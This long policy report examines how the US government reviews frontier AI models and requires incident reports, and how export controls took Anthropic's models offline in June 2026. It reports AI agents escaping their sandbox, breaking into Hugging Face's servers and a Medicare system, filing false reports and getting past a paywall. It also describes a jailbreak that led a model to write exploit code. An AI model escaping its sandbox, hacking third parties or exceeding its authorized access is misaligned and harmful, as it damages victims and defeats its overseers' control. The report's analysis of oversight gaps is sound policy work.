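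One way the government can press AI companies to submit models for review is through its contracts. Tillipman argues that a purchasing office could rate suppliers higher if their models have gone through the review, and later refuse to consider any others. FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, developed in a similar way. It began as guidance for agencies and quickly became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to them, and Congress later wrote it into law. A main contractor can also pass such conditions on to its suppliers, so an AI company might have to meet them without signing a government contract itself.

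Tillipman wrote in June, before the framework existed, so this was a forecast. But companies already had reason to worry about disputes with a government customer. Earlier in 2026, a disagreement over a contract led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures. The ruling shows that a company can resist, but only by suing one of its largest potential customers.

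The threat that the government will use other legal powers is stronger evidence for the critics. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the disclaimer, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline. This didn't legally contradict the order, though Conner calls it a stark contradiction, because the disclaimer covers only "this section" and Trump left the agencies' existing powers untouched. That makes the clause less reassuring to a developer, who can decline the review without breaking any rule and still receive an order under a different law. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. Outsiders can't know whether it would have agreed anyway, but the timing makes it hard to treat its consent as entirely free.

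The order's defenders can point out that the companies welcomed it. Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step for American leadership. Tillipman attributes their enthusiasm to self-interest, since they expected to help write the terms and cooperation is the best argument against a compulsory system. Even so, companies that might gain from the arrangement were not necessarily forced into it. The industry also got the access period cut by two thirds before Trump signed the order, which an intimidated industry might not have done.

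Speed is the best argument for the administration's cooperative approach. GPT-5.6 went from limited to general release in twelve days, and the agencies built the framework in about two months. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the proposals in an earlier House report on AI had become obsolete because of advances in technology. A detailed statute could become outdated just as quickly. But Congress could also set the procedure in law and let an agency update the tests, so speed does not explain why the public can't read the framework.

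The critics have the better case on secrecy. Tillipman objects to hiding the standard itself and to giving companies no real way to challenge a designation, though she accepts that the test questions should stay confidential, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them. She wants CAISI to publish a common method and let accredited outside assessors do much of the testing, with the NSA adding classified details about threats. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger AI rules, complains that people outside the companies cannot tell whether the framework protects them.

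Secret criteria could also hide favoritism. Conner gives a hypothetical example in which the administration accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects the Democratic National Committee. Outsiders would have trouble detecting such favoritism. He concedes that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. His main demand is that Congress set the conditions and let courts review the decision.

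Neither side's description fully fits the evidence from 2026. The review is not legally a license, but the government did delay one major release by asking, just after it had shown what else it could do. A licensing statute would normally give companies published criteria and a right to appeal, and they now have neither. It would also tell officials what they may do when a developer refuses. For now, they would have to find another law that fits the case, as the Commerce Department did in June.

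## What must AI companies report, and what can the government still not see?

No federal law written for AI requires developers to report a training run, a worrying test result or an escaped agent. The government had a similar requirement for about a year, until President Trump ended it in January 2025. California now requires developers to report the worst incidents to a state office, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. Most of what federal officials otherwise know comes from companies, victims or outside researchers who chose to tell them.

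CAISI's testing agreements, the early-access framework and the October guidance on control incidents all rely on companies cooperating voluntarily, and a company can stop at any time.

### The power to ask questions

The Defense Production Act is mostly about getting factories to make things, but Section 705 also lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he considers it necessary for carrying out the act. The president has delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose export control office, BIS, uses it to survey industries that matter to defense. Companies must answer these surveys, and willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. BIS last surveyed the AI industry in 1994, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI.

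President Biden put the power to a new use in Executive Order 14110. Companies developing the most capable models, or intending to, had to report how they trained the models and secured the training, who held the weights and how those weights were protected, and how the models performed when experts tried to make them misbehave. By January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department had begun demanding this information, but it told the public almost nothing about what it asked for.

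In September 2024, BIS proposed a regulation to make the reports routine. It would have required a company to notify BIS every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) or planned to do so within six months. Owners of the largest computing clusters would also have had to report. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

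Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups doubted that Biden's reporting requirement was legal. They argued that the act concerns production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The institute's memo calls both arguments legally dubious, and the first is weak because a duty to report doesn't stop anyone from building a model. A better objection is that earlier surveys were one-time, while Biden wanted reports indefinitely. In 1992, President George H.W. Bush had warned that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. No company had sued when the institute wrote its memo, so no court had settled the question.

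BIS had not finished the regulation when Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and the regulation never took effect. The revocation left Section 705 in place because it is part of a statute, which Congress renews for a few years at a time (the 2019 renewal ran to September 2025). As long as the statute is in force, a president can have BIS send AI developers a new survey without asking Congress, so the lack of federal reports on training runs is partly a choice.

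Such quarterly reports would have been of limited use in July 2026. BIS might have learned from them that OpenAI had a powerful research model and how it performed in tests. But they would have come far too late to alert anyone that OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's servers, an incident that lasted three days.

### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold BIS had proposed. The full text is in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, under *California SB 53* (2025). Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. Federal officials, like the public, can read these documents except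 for passages the company removes to protect trade secrets or security.

A developer must also report any of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.
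3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

These definitions leave out a great deal. If a foreign spy copied a model's weights and nobody got hurt, the first category would not apply. The Hugging Face break-in injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it could fit only the fourth category. OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate that the company hadn't intended, in tests meant to measure hacking, not deception. But a lawyer could argue either way about whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether this showed a higher catastrophic risk. The public can't find out how OpenAI read the law, because incident reports are exempt from California's public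 records act.

Stix and colleagues cite SB 53 as an early law that addresses loss of control, and warn that without a clear definition, governments may miss early warnings. SB 53 doesn't define the term, so the developer must first decide whether an incident counts as loss of control.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That could be the FBI, and this is the only SB 53 requirement that might lead a company to report directly to a federal agency. Other reports reach the federal government only if California sends them. The state's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services are allowed, but not required, to forward incident reports after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

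To simplify reporting, California's emergency office may also accept a federal law or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if its standards are at least as strict. A developer that chose this route would violate state law if it failed to follow the federal document. In principle, California could therefore give legal force to federal guidance that is voluntary everywhere else. The October guidance, under which developers should notify the government, could serve as a substitute only if the state found its reporting standards strict enough.

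SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a Pentagon contract required a developer to keep a model's failures secret, the developer might not have to report them to California.

Only the state attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company it applies to. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

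The attorney general can also use other laws. In mid-November 2026, Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations. A lawsuit can reveal much more than a short incident report because the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, but it will take far longer than 15 days.

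### What New York will require

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and that the amendments aligned some key definitions with California's.

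The main difference is New York's 72-hour deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces Hochul's signing memo, which says the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, whereas California's deadline runs from when the incident is discovered. A company that investigates slowly could therefore delay New York's deadline, even though it looks much stricter.

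Reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. The office can approve federal rules or guidance as an alternative standard, much as California's can, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, says a report must give the date of the incident, a short description, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The state attorney general will enforce the law, and private citizens cannot sue under it.

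The Medicare case illustrates how these deadlines could lead to earlier reporting. OpenAI had recorded that break-in by August 12 but did not write to the Australian agency until September 10. If the break-in had counted as a critical safety incident, and August 12 as the day of discovery, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by August 27. New York's deadline could have fallen as early as August 15. But nobody was hurt, so OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that the break-in met neither state's definition.

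### The federal rule on cyber incidents

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing they have occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. But the duty begins only once CISA has issued a final regulation. CISA proposed one in April 2024 and missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for finishing it. Mascellino reports that the final version went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10. The White House has not released the text, according to Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so the 2024 proposal is the only guide to the rule's reach. Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

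The biggest AI developers would probably fall under that proposal. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) explains that the proposal covers any organization that operates in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors and is too large to count as a small business. The sectors include information technology but not AI.

An escaped agent would not necessarily count as a reportable incident. A company must report an incident that it "experienced" itself, if the incident substantially compromises its data or systems, seriously affects safety, or significantly disrupts its operations. A significant compromise through a third party also counts. In July, these criteria would have fit Hugging Face's position much better than OpenAI's. OpenAI might have had to report that its agents took over a piece of its own software on July 5, if the damage was substantial,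 but probably not that they were attacking someone else. Anthropic's false visa applications compromised no system, so probably no one would have had to report them.

CIRCIA would therefore give CISA faster reports from a rogue agent's victims, but much less information from the agent's developer. Victims may not know that the intruder was an AI. CISA's new reporting form, introduced in November, asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. A rogue agent might fit several of these categories, but CISA would not know from any of them that it should contact the developer.

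Under CIRCIA, regulators may not base enforcement on what a company writes in its report, and the company keeps its legal privileges. These protections weaken the claim that compulsory reporting must make companies defensive. A report to California would still not replace one to CISA, because CIRCIA excuses a company only when it has made a similar report to another federal agency.

A related regulation would require federal contractors to report breaches of sensitive government data within 72 hours. It was close to completion in October, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026). It would apply to AI developers that hold such data, but it concerns that data, not the developers' models.

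| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | California Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | In force | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, possibly federal |
| RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determination | New York Department of Financial Services |
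| CIRCIA | Final regulation under White House review on November 10 | Serious cyber incident that the company experiences | 72 hours from reasonable belief | CISA |

### Employees who raise an alarm

An employee may know about a dangerous model long before any reporting deadline starts. SB 53 forbids developers to punish or silence certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's reporting rules. These employees may report to a manager who can investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

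The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and tell them every month what the company has done in response. Officers and directors receive the reports at least once a quarter, except for any report about them.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds an alarming log file would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. An employee who works in another state may have even less protection.

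SB 53's whistleblower protections help the federal government more than its incident reports do, because an employee can go directly to a federal agency without waiting for California to forward a report. California also has a whistleblower hotline that these employees can use, while no federal hotline for AI emergencies is publicly known.

### Attempts to override the state laws

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Overriding California's and New York's laws would generally take an act of Congress, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares the two states' laws with those of China and the European Union.

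Members of Congress have drafted such acts. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed to override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws and would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither draft had become law by early December.

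Supporters of a single national standard have a reasonable case. From January, a developer will have to report the same incident to two states, under deadlines that start at different times, and those states may not share the reports with the federal government. A single federal report could replace both. But if Congress removed the state requirements without adding a federal one, the country would lose its only compulsory incident reports on frontier models.

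### Models that stay inside the company

The most serious gap in what the government can see is how companies use their own models internally, because a company usually has its strongest model before anyone else can use it. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it makes a new model available to others, so a model that never leaves the company, like the research model in the Hugging Face case, may never need one. The early-access framework has the same gap.

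California has started to close this gap. The largest developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The clause that lets California forward incident reports to the federal government does not mention these summaries. Federal officials may therefore never see the summaries, which are the only regular reports on the models that worry them most.

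California's legislators had a reason for the secrecy, since describing how a model evades oversight could help people misuse or steal it. OpenAI has also published cases about its own agents, though months late. A quarterly summary would arrive too late to help contain an agent that is already outside its sandbox.

### Training runs and near misses

No federal rule has replaced Biden's requirement that companies report large training runs. California's SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts such a run, but doesn't require it to disclose that the run has started. Federal officials can ask companies about their training runs, and those that want good relations with the government may answer.

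A crude list of models would be better than none, because officials can't ask how a model behaves if they don't know it exists. Critics of the old requirement doubt that the information is worth collecting, because the number of operations used to train a model is a crude measure of what it can do, and a smaller model may turn out to be more dangerous than a larger one. California's legislators partly acknowledged this problem by telling the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions in their law every year.

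Near misses are even harder for the government to see. SB 53 mostly requires companies to report incidents that cause an injury or a catastrophe, and CIRCIA requires a report only when the reporting company suffers substantial harm. Neither law would have made OpenAI tell anyone about the agent its staff saw on the internet in late May. The October guidance defines near misses, but it is voluntary.

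There may be many such cases. In November, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. These are allegations based on newspaper reports, but nobody outside the companies has a better count.

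Businesses that would have to file reports make the opposite complaint. According to Fein and colleagues, several speakers at CISA's public meetings in June said that the proposed definition of an incident was already so broad that the agency would receive too many trivial reports. Their concern is reasonable, because OpenAI had to search billions of agent runs to find the Medicare case, and a rule that covered every odd action would make the important ones hard to find. A duty to report only when an agent leaves its sandbox or disables monitoring would produce far fewer reports while still covering the incidents an official would want to read about.

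### Open-weight and foreign models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see who runs the model or switch it off. Anyone can remove the safeguards and run the model on a rented server. The duties in SB 53 fall on the developer, which may not know this has happened. Hochul's memo allows for this problem by letting a developer explain in its report how little it knows about a model that someone else has modified. Members of the public can also report incidents to California, but a person running a dangerous copy is unlikely to report it.

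Supporters of open models reply that openness makes a model easier to examine. CAISI can download an open model and test it without anyone's permission, as it did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. But such tests only show what the model can do, and the government still has no way to see where the copies are or what people are doing with them.

Foreign developers have no legal duty to report to the US government, and they share little with it voluntarily. According to Zhang and colleagues, Chinese companies must register public-facing AI services with their own regulators and pass a security assessment first. The United States doesn't receive those assessments. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and for self-replication, which bears directly on loss of control, but has not published the results. To learn about an unreleased Chinese model, American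 officials would have to depend on their intelligence agencies, and the public can't know how much those agencies have found.

### News that arrives secondhand

Federal officials often hear about an incident from someone other than the developer, as they did from Hugging Face in July. According to the plaintiffs in the November lawsuit, AI agents also tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data, and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The news reports cited by the plaintiffs attribute the last two incidents to Anthropic's models. A police department or university affected by such an incident has no obvious reason to tell a federal AI office.

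Under the present laws, reports would also take an indirect route to the federal government. A developer has 15 days to report to California, which then has no deadline for deciding whether to tell Washington. European officials could hear sooner. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Zhang and colleagues summarize, companies report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two. The code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must show in some other way that they meet the EU's binding rules.

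The administration does not deny this problem, and its AI task force is designing a process for early warnings. Associations of infrastructure operators also want Congress to pass a ten-year renewal of the expiring 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, according to *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026). If the law lapsed, the government would also get less information secondhand.

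### What spies may not collect, and who would read the reports

US intelligence agencies generally may not use their powers against American companies. Under Executive Order 12333 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a company incorporated in the United States normally counts as a "US person". To target its communications, an agency generally needs a court order based on probable cause that the company is working for a foreign power. The FBI can get a search warrant in a criminal case, but that requires probable cause of a crime, and training a risky model is not a crime. The NSA may therefore be allowed to collect information about a laboratory in Beijing that it could not lawfully collect about one in San Francisco.

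Congress and presidents adopted these limits after investigations in the 1970s found that the agencies had spied on Americans. Loosening them would be a worse way to find out about training runs than having BIS send the company a questionnaire, which section 705 allows. But the limits mean that the Director of National Intelligence, who leads the AI task force, can't use his agencies to fill most of the gaps described here.

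The government would also need more people who can understand the additional information. CISA had hundreds of critical vacancies in September, while it was finishing the CIRCIA regulation (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). CISA's leaders say they are ready, but the reports could start arriving before new staff know their jobs. An analyst who has only dealt with human hackers may also not recognize an AI agent acting on its own. California has the same difficulty because its emergency office is used to wildfires and earthquakes.

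### Who sees what

| What there is to see | Who sees it | By duty or by consent |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | The developer, and officials it chooses to tell | Consent |
| Safety frameworks and reports on newly released models | Everyone, with some passages removed | Duty under SB 53 |
| A model before its release | CAISI and the agencies in the early-access framework | Consent |
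| Risks from internal deployment | California's emergency office, in summary | Duty under SB 53; no federal duty |
| Critical safety incidents | California's emergency office; New York's financial regulator from January 2027 | Duty to the states; federal agencies depend on forwarding or consent |
| Imminent danger to life from a frontier model | An appropriate authority, possibly the FBI | Duty under SB 53 |
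| Near misses and most small escapes | The developer, if it notices | Consent |
| Break-ins at civilian federal agencies | CISA, if the agency notices | Duty |
| Break-ins at private infrastructure companies | The victim, and often CISA or the FBI | Mostly consent until CIRCIA takes effect |
| Employees' warnings | A manager, California's attorney general or a federal agency | The employee's choice, with legal protection for some |
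| Abilities of open-weight models | Anyone who tests them | No permission needed |
| Use of open-weight models after release | Nobody has a full view | Neither |
| Unreleased foreign models | Their developers, perhaps their own governments, and US intelligence to an unknown extent | Neither |

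## How did export controls take an AI model offline in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, after Anthropic agreed to several conditions. Commerce used a law that Congress passed to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals. That law does not expressly authorize any official to shut down a product in the United States.

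### What the law controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main statute on exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which require a license for some exports, depending on the item, the country, the recipient and the purpose.

The definition of an export in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) covers any shipment or transmission out of the country, and also the release of "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call such a release a "deemed export", because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. If a Chinese engineer on a work visa reads controlled chip designs in a Texas office, the employer may need the same license as if it had sent the designs to China. A foreign person is, roughly, a company incorporated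 abroad or anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or receives it in speech or writing. Using a program usually reveals neither. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that BIS accepted in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The regulations also exclude published, unclassified technology and software. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines "published" as available to the public without restrictions on further sharing.

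The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually adds new export controls by publishing a rule, but it can also impose them by notifying a single company. Section 744.22 of its regulations lets it do this when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up serving a military intelligence service in China, Russia, Iran or one of several other countries. BIS tells the company which exports need a license, then reviews any application with a presumption of denial.

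ECRA has a similar provision for new technologies. It requires the president and several departments to run a process, including a public comment period, for identifying technologies essential to national security. Commerce then controls the technologies identified, and it may use interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required" (GovInfo, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*).

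Trade lawyers call these notices "is informed" letters. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters take effect immediately, and the public may never see them.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use for hacking and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who use it to defend computer systems. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

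Within three days the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers' prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

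The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks, the former AI czar, said it could make a cyber weapon work. In his account, which Rozenshtein summarizes, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that a demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor flaws that were already known.

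Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times published Bloomberg's report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for a license before exporting either model to any country or to any foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and ECRA allows up to 20 years in prison for a willful violation.

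Lutnick relied on both of the powers described above. The only danger he identified was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or another country of concern might get the models. He did not mention the jailbreak or any test result, so Anthropic had to work out from its conversations with officials what it was supposed to fix.

The order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking internet addresses in other countries. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and Lutnick had given it no time to build one. It therefore disabled both models for all users, including Americans, whom Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off. Its older models kept running.

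Anthropic complied but objected publicly. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. But Anthropic also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

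### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost every day, including at the Commerce Department on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which removed the restrictions on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

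He withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30. According to the Reuters report in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to three things:

- to look for security risks in the models and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to tell the government about any malicious activity

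Lutnick could reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke these commitments. He had used an order covering two models to get commitments about future ones. Anthropic's own list of commitments goes further. It includes early government access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and a share of the company's computing power for government testing. Some of the listed commitments continued work Anthropic was already doing.

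The technical fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that recognizes dangerous requests and blocks them. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company doubts that the jailbreak was dangerous. When it gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

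Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and no government evaluation is publicly available to compare it with. But the company also says that CAISI, Commerce's testing office, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide ban. Officials could fairly answer that they had to act on a credible warning from Amazon before anyone had checked it, but that would explain the first few days of the ban better than the last week, when Fable 5 was still offline for everyone.

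### What Congress asked and what BIS answered

Within a week, on June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the U.S. House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military intelligence risk, whether unrestricted models could do the same things, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. They also asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public process that ECRA requires for emerging technologies.

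Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments have to review license applications, but BIS can send an "is informed" letter without their review. Kessler said the decision came from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not from a phone call. When asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models.

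One congressman asked what would make the next developer cooperate with the voluntary early-access framework. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it. He also said he did not think more regulation meant more national security. Developers can reasonably conclude from these answers that BIS would rather keep the threat of individual letters than publish a rule.

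On August 3, 2026, five Democrats in the U.S. Senate wrote to Lutnick, two other cabinet secretaries, the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly accepted that the administration might have been responding to a real danger. They objected to what they called an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach", and asked nine questions, to be answered within 30 days. The most important ones concern standards and legal authority:

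- How does the government decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and how does it tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk?
- Which laws does it intend to use, and will it use export controls again on foreign nationals inside the United States?
- Which officials decide, and how can a company present evidence or appeal?
- When officials informally ask a company to change a model and mention a possible export control, what is their legal authority, and do they keep a record?

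The last question matters because a company that gives in to an informal request, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, never gets an order it could challenge.

Kessler's testimony had covered a little of this by describing who reviews an "is informed" letter, but it left out the criteria and any appeal. Officials presented the early-access framework to companies the day after the senators wrote. The framework may contain criteria, but it is unpublished, so it is not the public process the senators had asked about.

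The senators also argued that customers may switch to Chinese models if they fear that an American one may disappear overnight. As evidence, they wrote that one Chinese AI company's stock price had roughly doubled after the June 12 order. Stock prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence for a lasting shift. The worry is still reasonable, especially for hospitals or power companies that build a model into their daily work. But any government power to stop a model quickly, even one that Congress had written carefully, would create some of this uncertainty. Publishing the criteria for using that power would reduce the uncertainty by letting customers judge the risk beforehand.

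### How far the same order could reach

Anthropic took two of the world's most capable models offline within hours of receiving the order by letter. In July, OpenAI needed ten days to find and shut down every version of the research model that had attacked Hugging Face. But Anthropic only had to close a service it ran itself, and it could keep the weights and continue using the models internally. The June case is therefore weak evidence of how fast officials could stop a model that has spread to machines its developer doesn't know about.

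The speed of the shutdown also depended on Anthropic's decision to obey an order it considered wrong. Most large companies would do the same when their executives face possible criminal charges.

The table applies the June order's legal theory to other situations.

| Who has the model | Would a license requirement for foreign access apply? |
|---|---|
| A foreign data center that receives the weights | Yes, this is the clearest case |
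| Foreign employees who work with the weights in the United States | Very likely, as a deemed export |
| Foreign customers who send questions over the internet | Disputed |
| American customers | No, but they lose access if the developer can't separate them from foreign ones |
| American employees using an unreleased model inside the company | No |
| Anyone, once the developer has freely published the weights | Probably not, because of the exclusion for published software |

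Export controls only partly restrict how a company uses a model internally, which is their most serious weakness for addressing loss of control. If Lutnick had sent OpenAI the same letter about its research model in early July, the company would have had to keep its foreign staff away from the model. But American staff could have continued the hacking tests, and automated runs could have continued on American servers. Rozenshtein also points out that barring foreign researchers may exclude some of the people best able to fix the problem. Lutnick seems to have recognized this on June 26, when he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5.

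BIS could regulate the American staff directly, but only for certain activities. ECRA allows some control over what US persons do, even when they export nothing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) lists the activities Congress had in mind, and they all involve nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, or foreign military intelligence services. A company that tests a model in its own data center and fails to contain it is doing none of these things, unless the model is helping someone with one of them.

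The order may also be less effective against a developer with a system for verifying its customers' citizenship, because the developer could cut off foreign users and keep serving Americans. The June shutdown was global because Anthropic lacked such a system, so officials can't count on another order to take a model away from everyone.

### Would the order survive in court?

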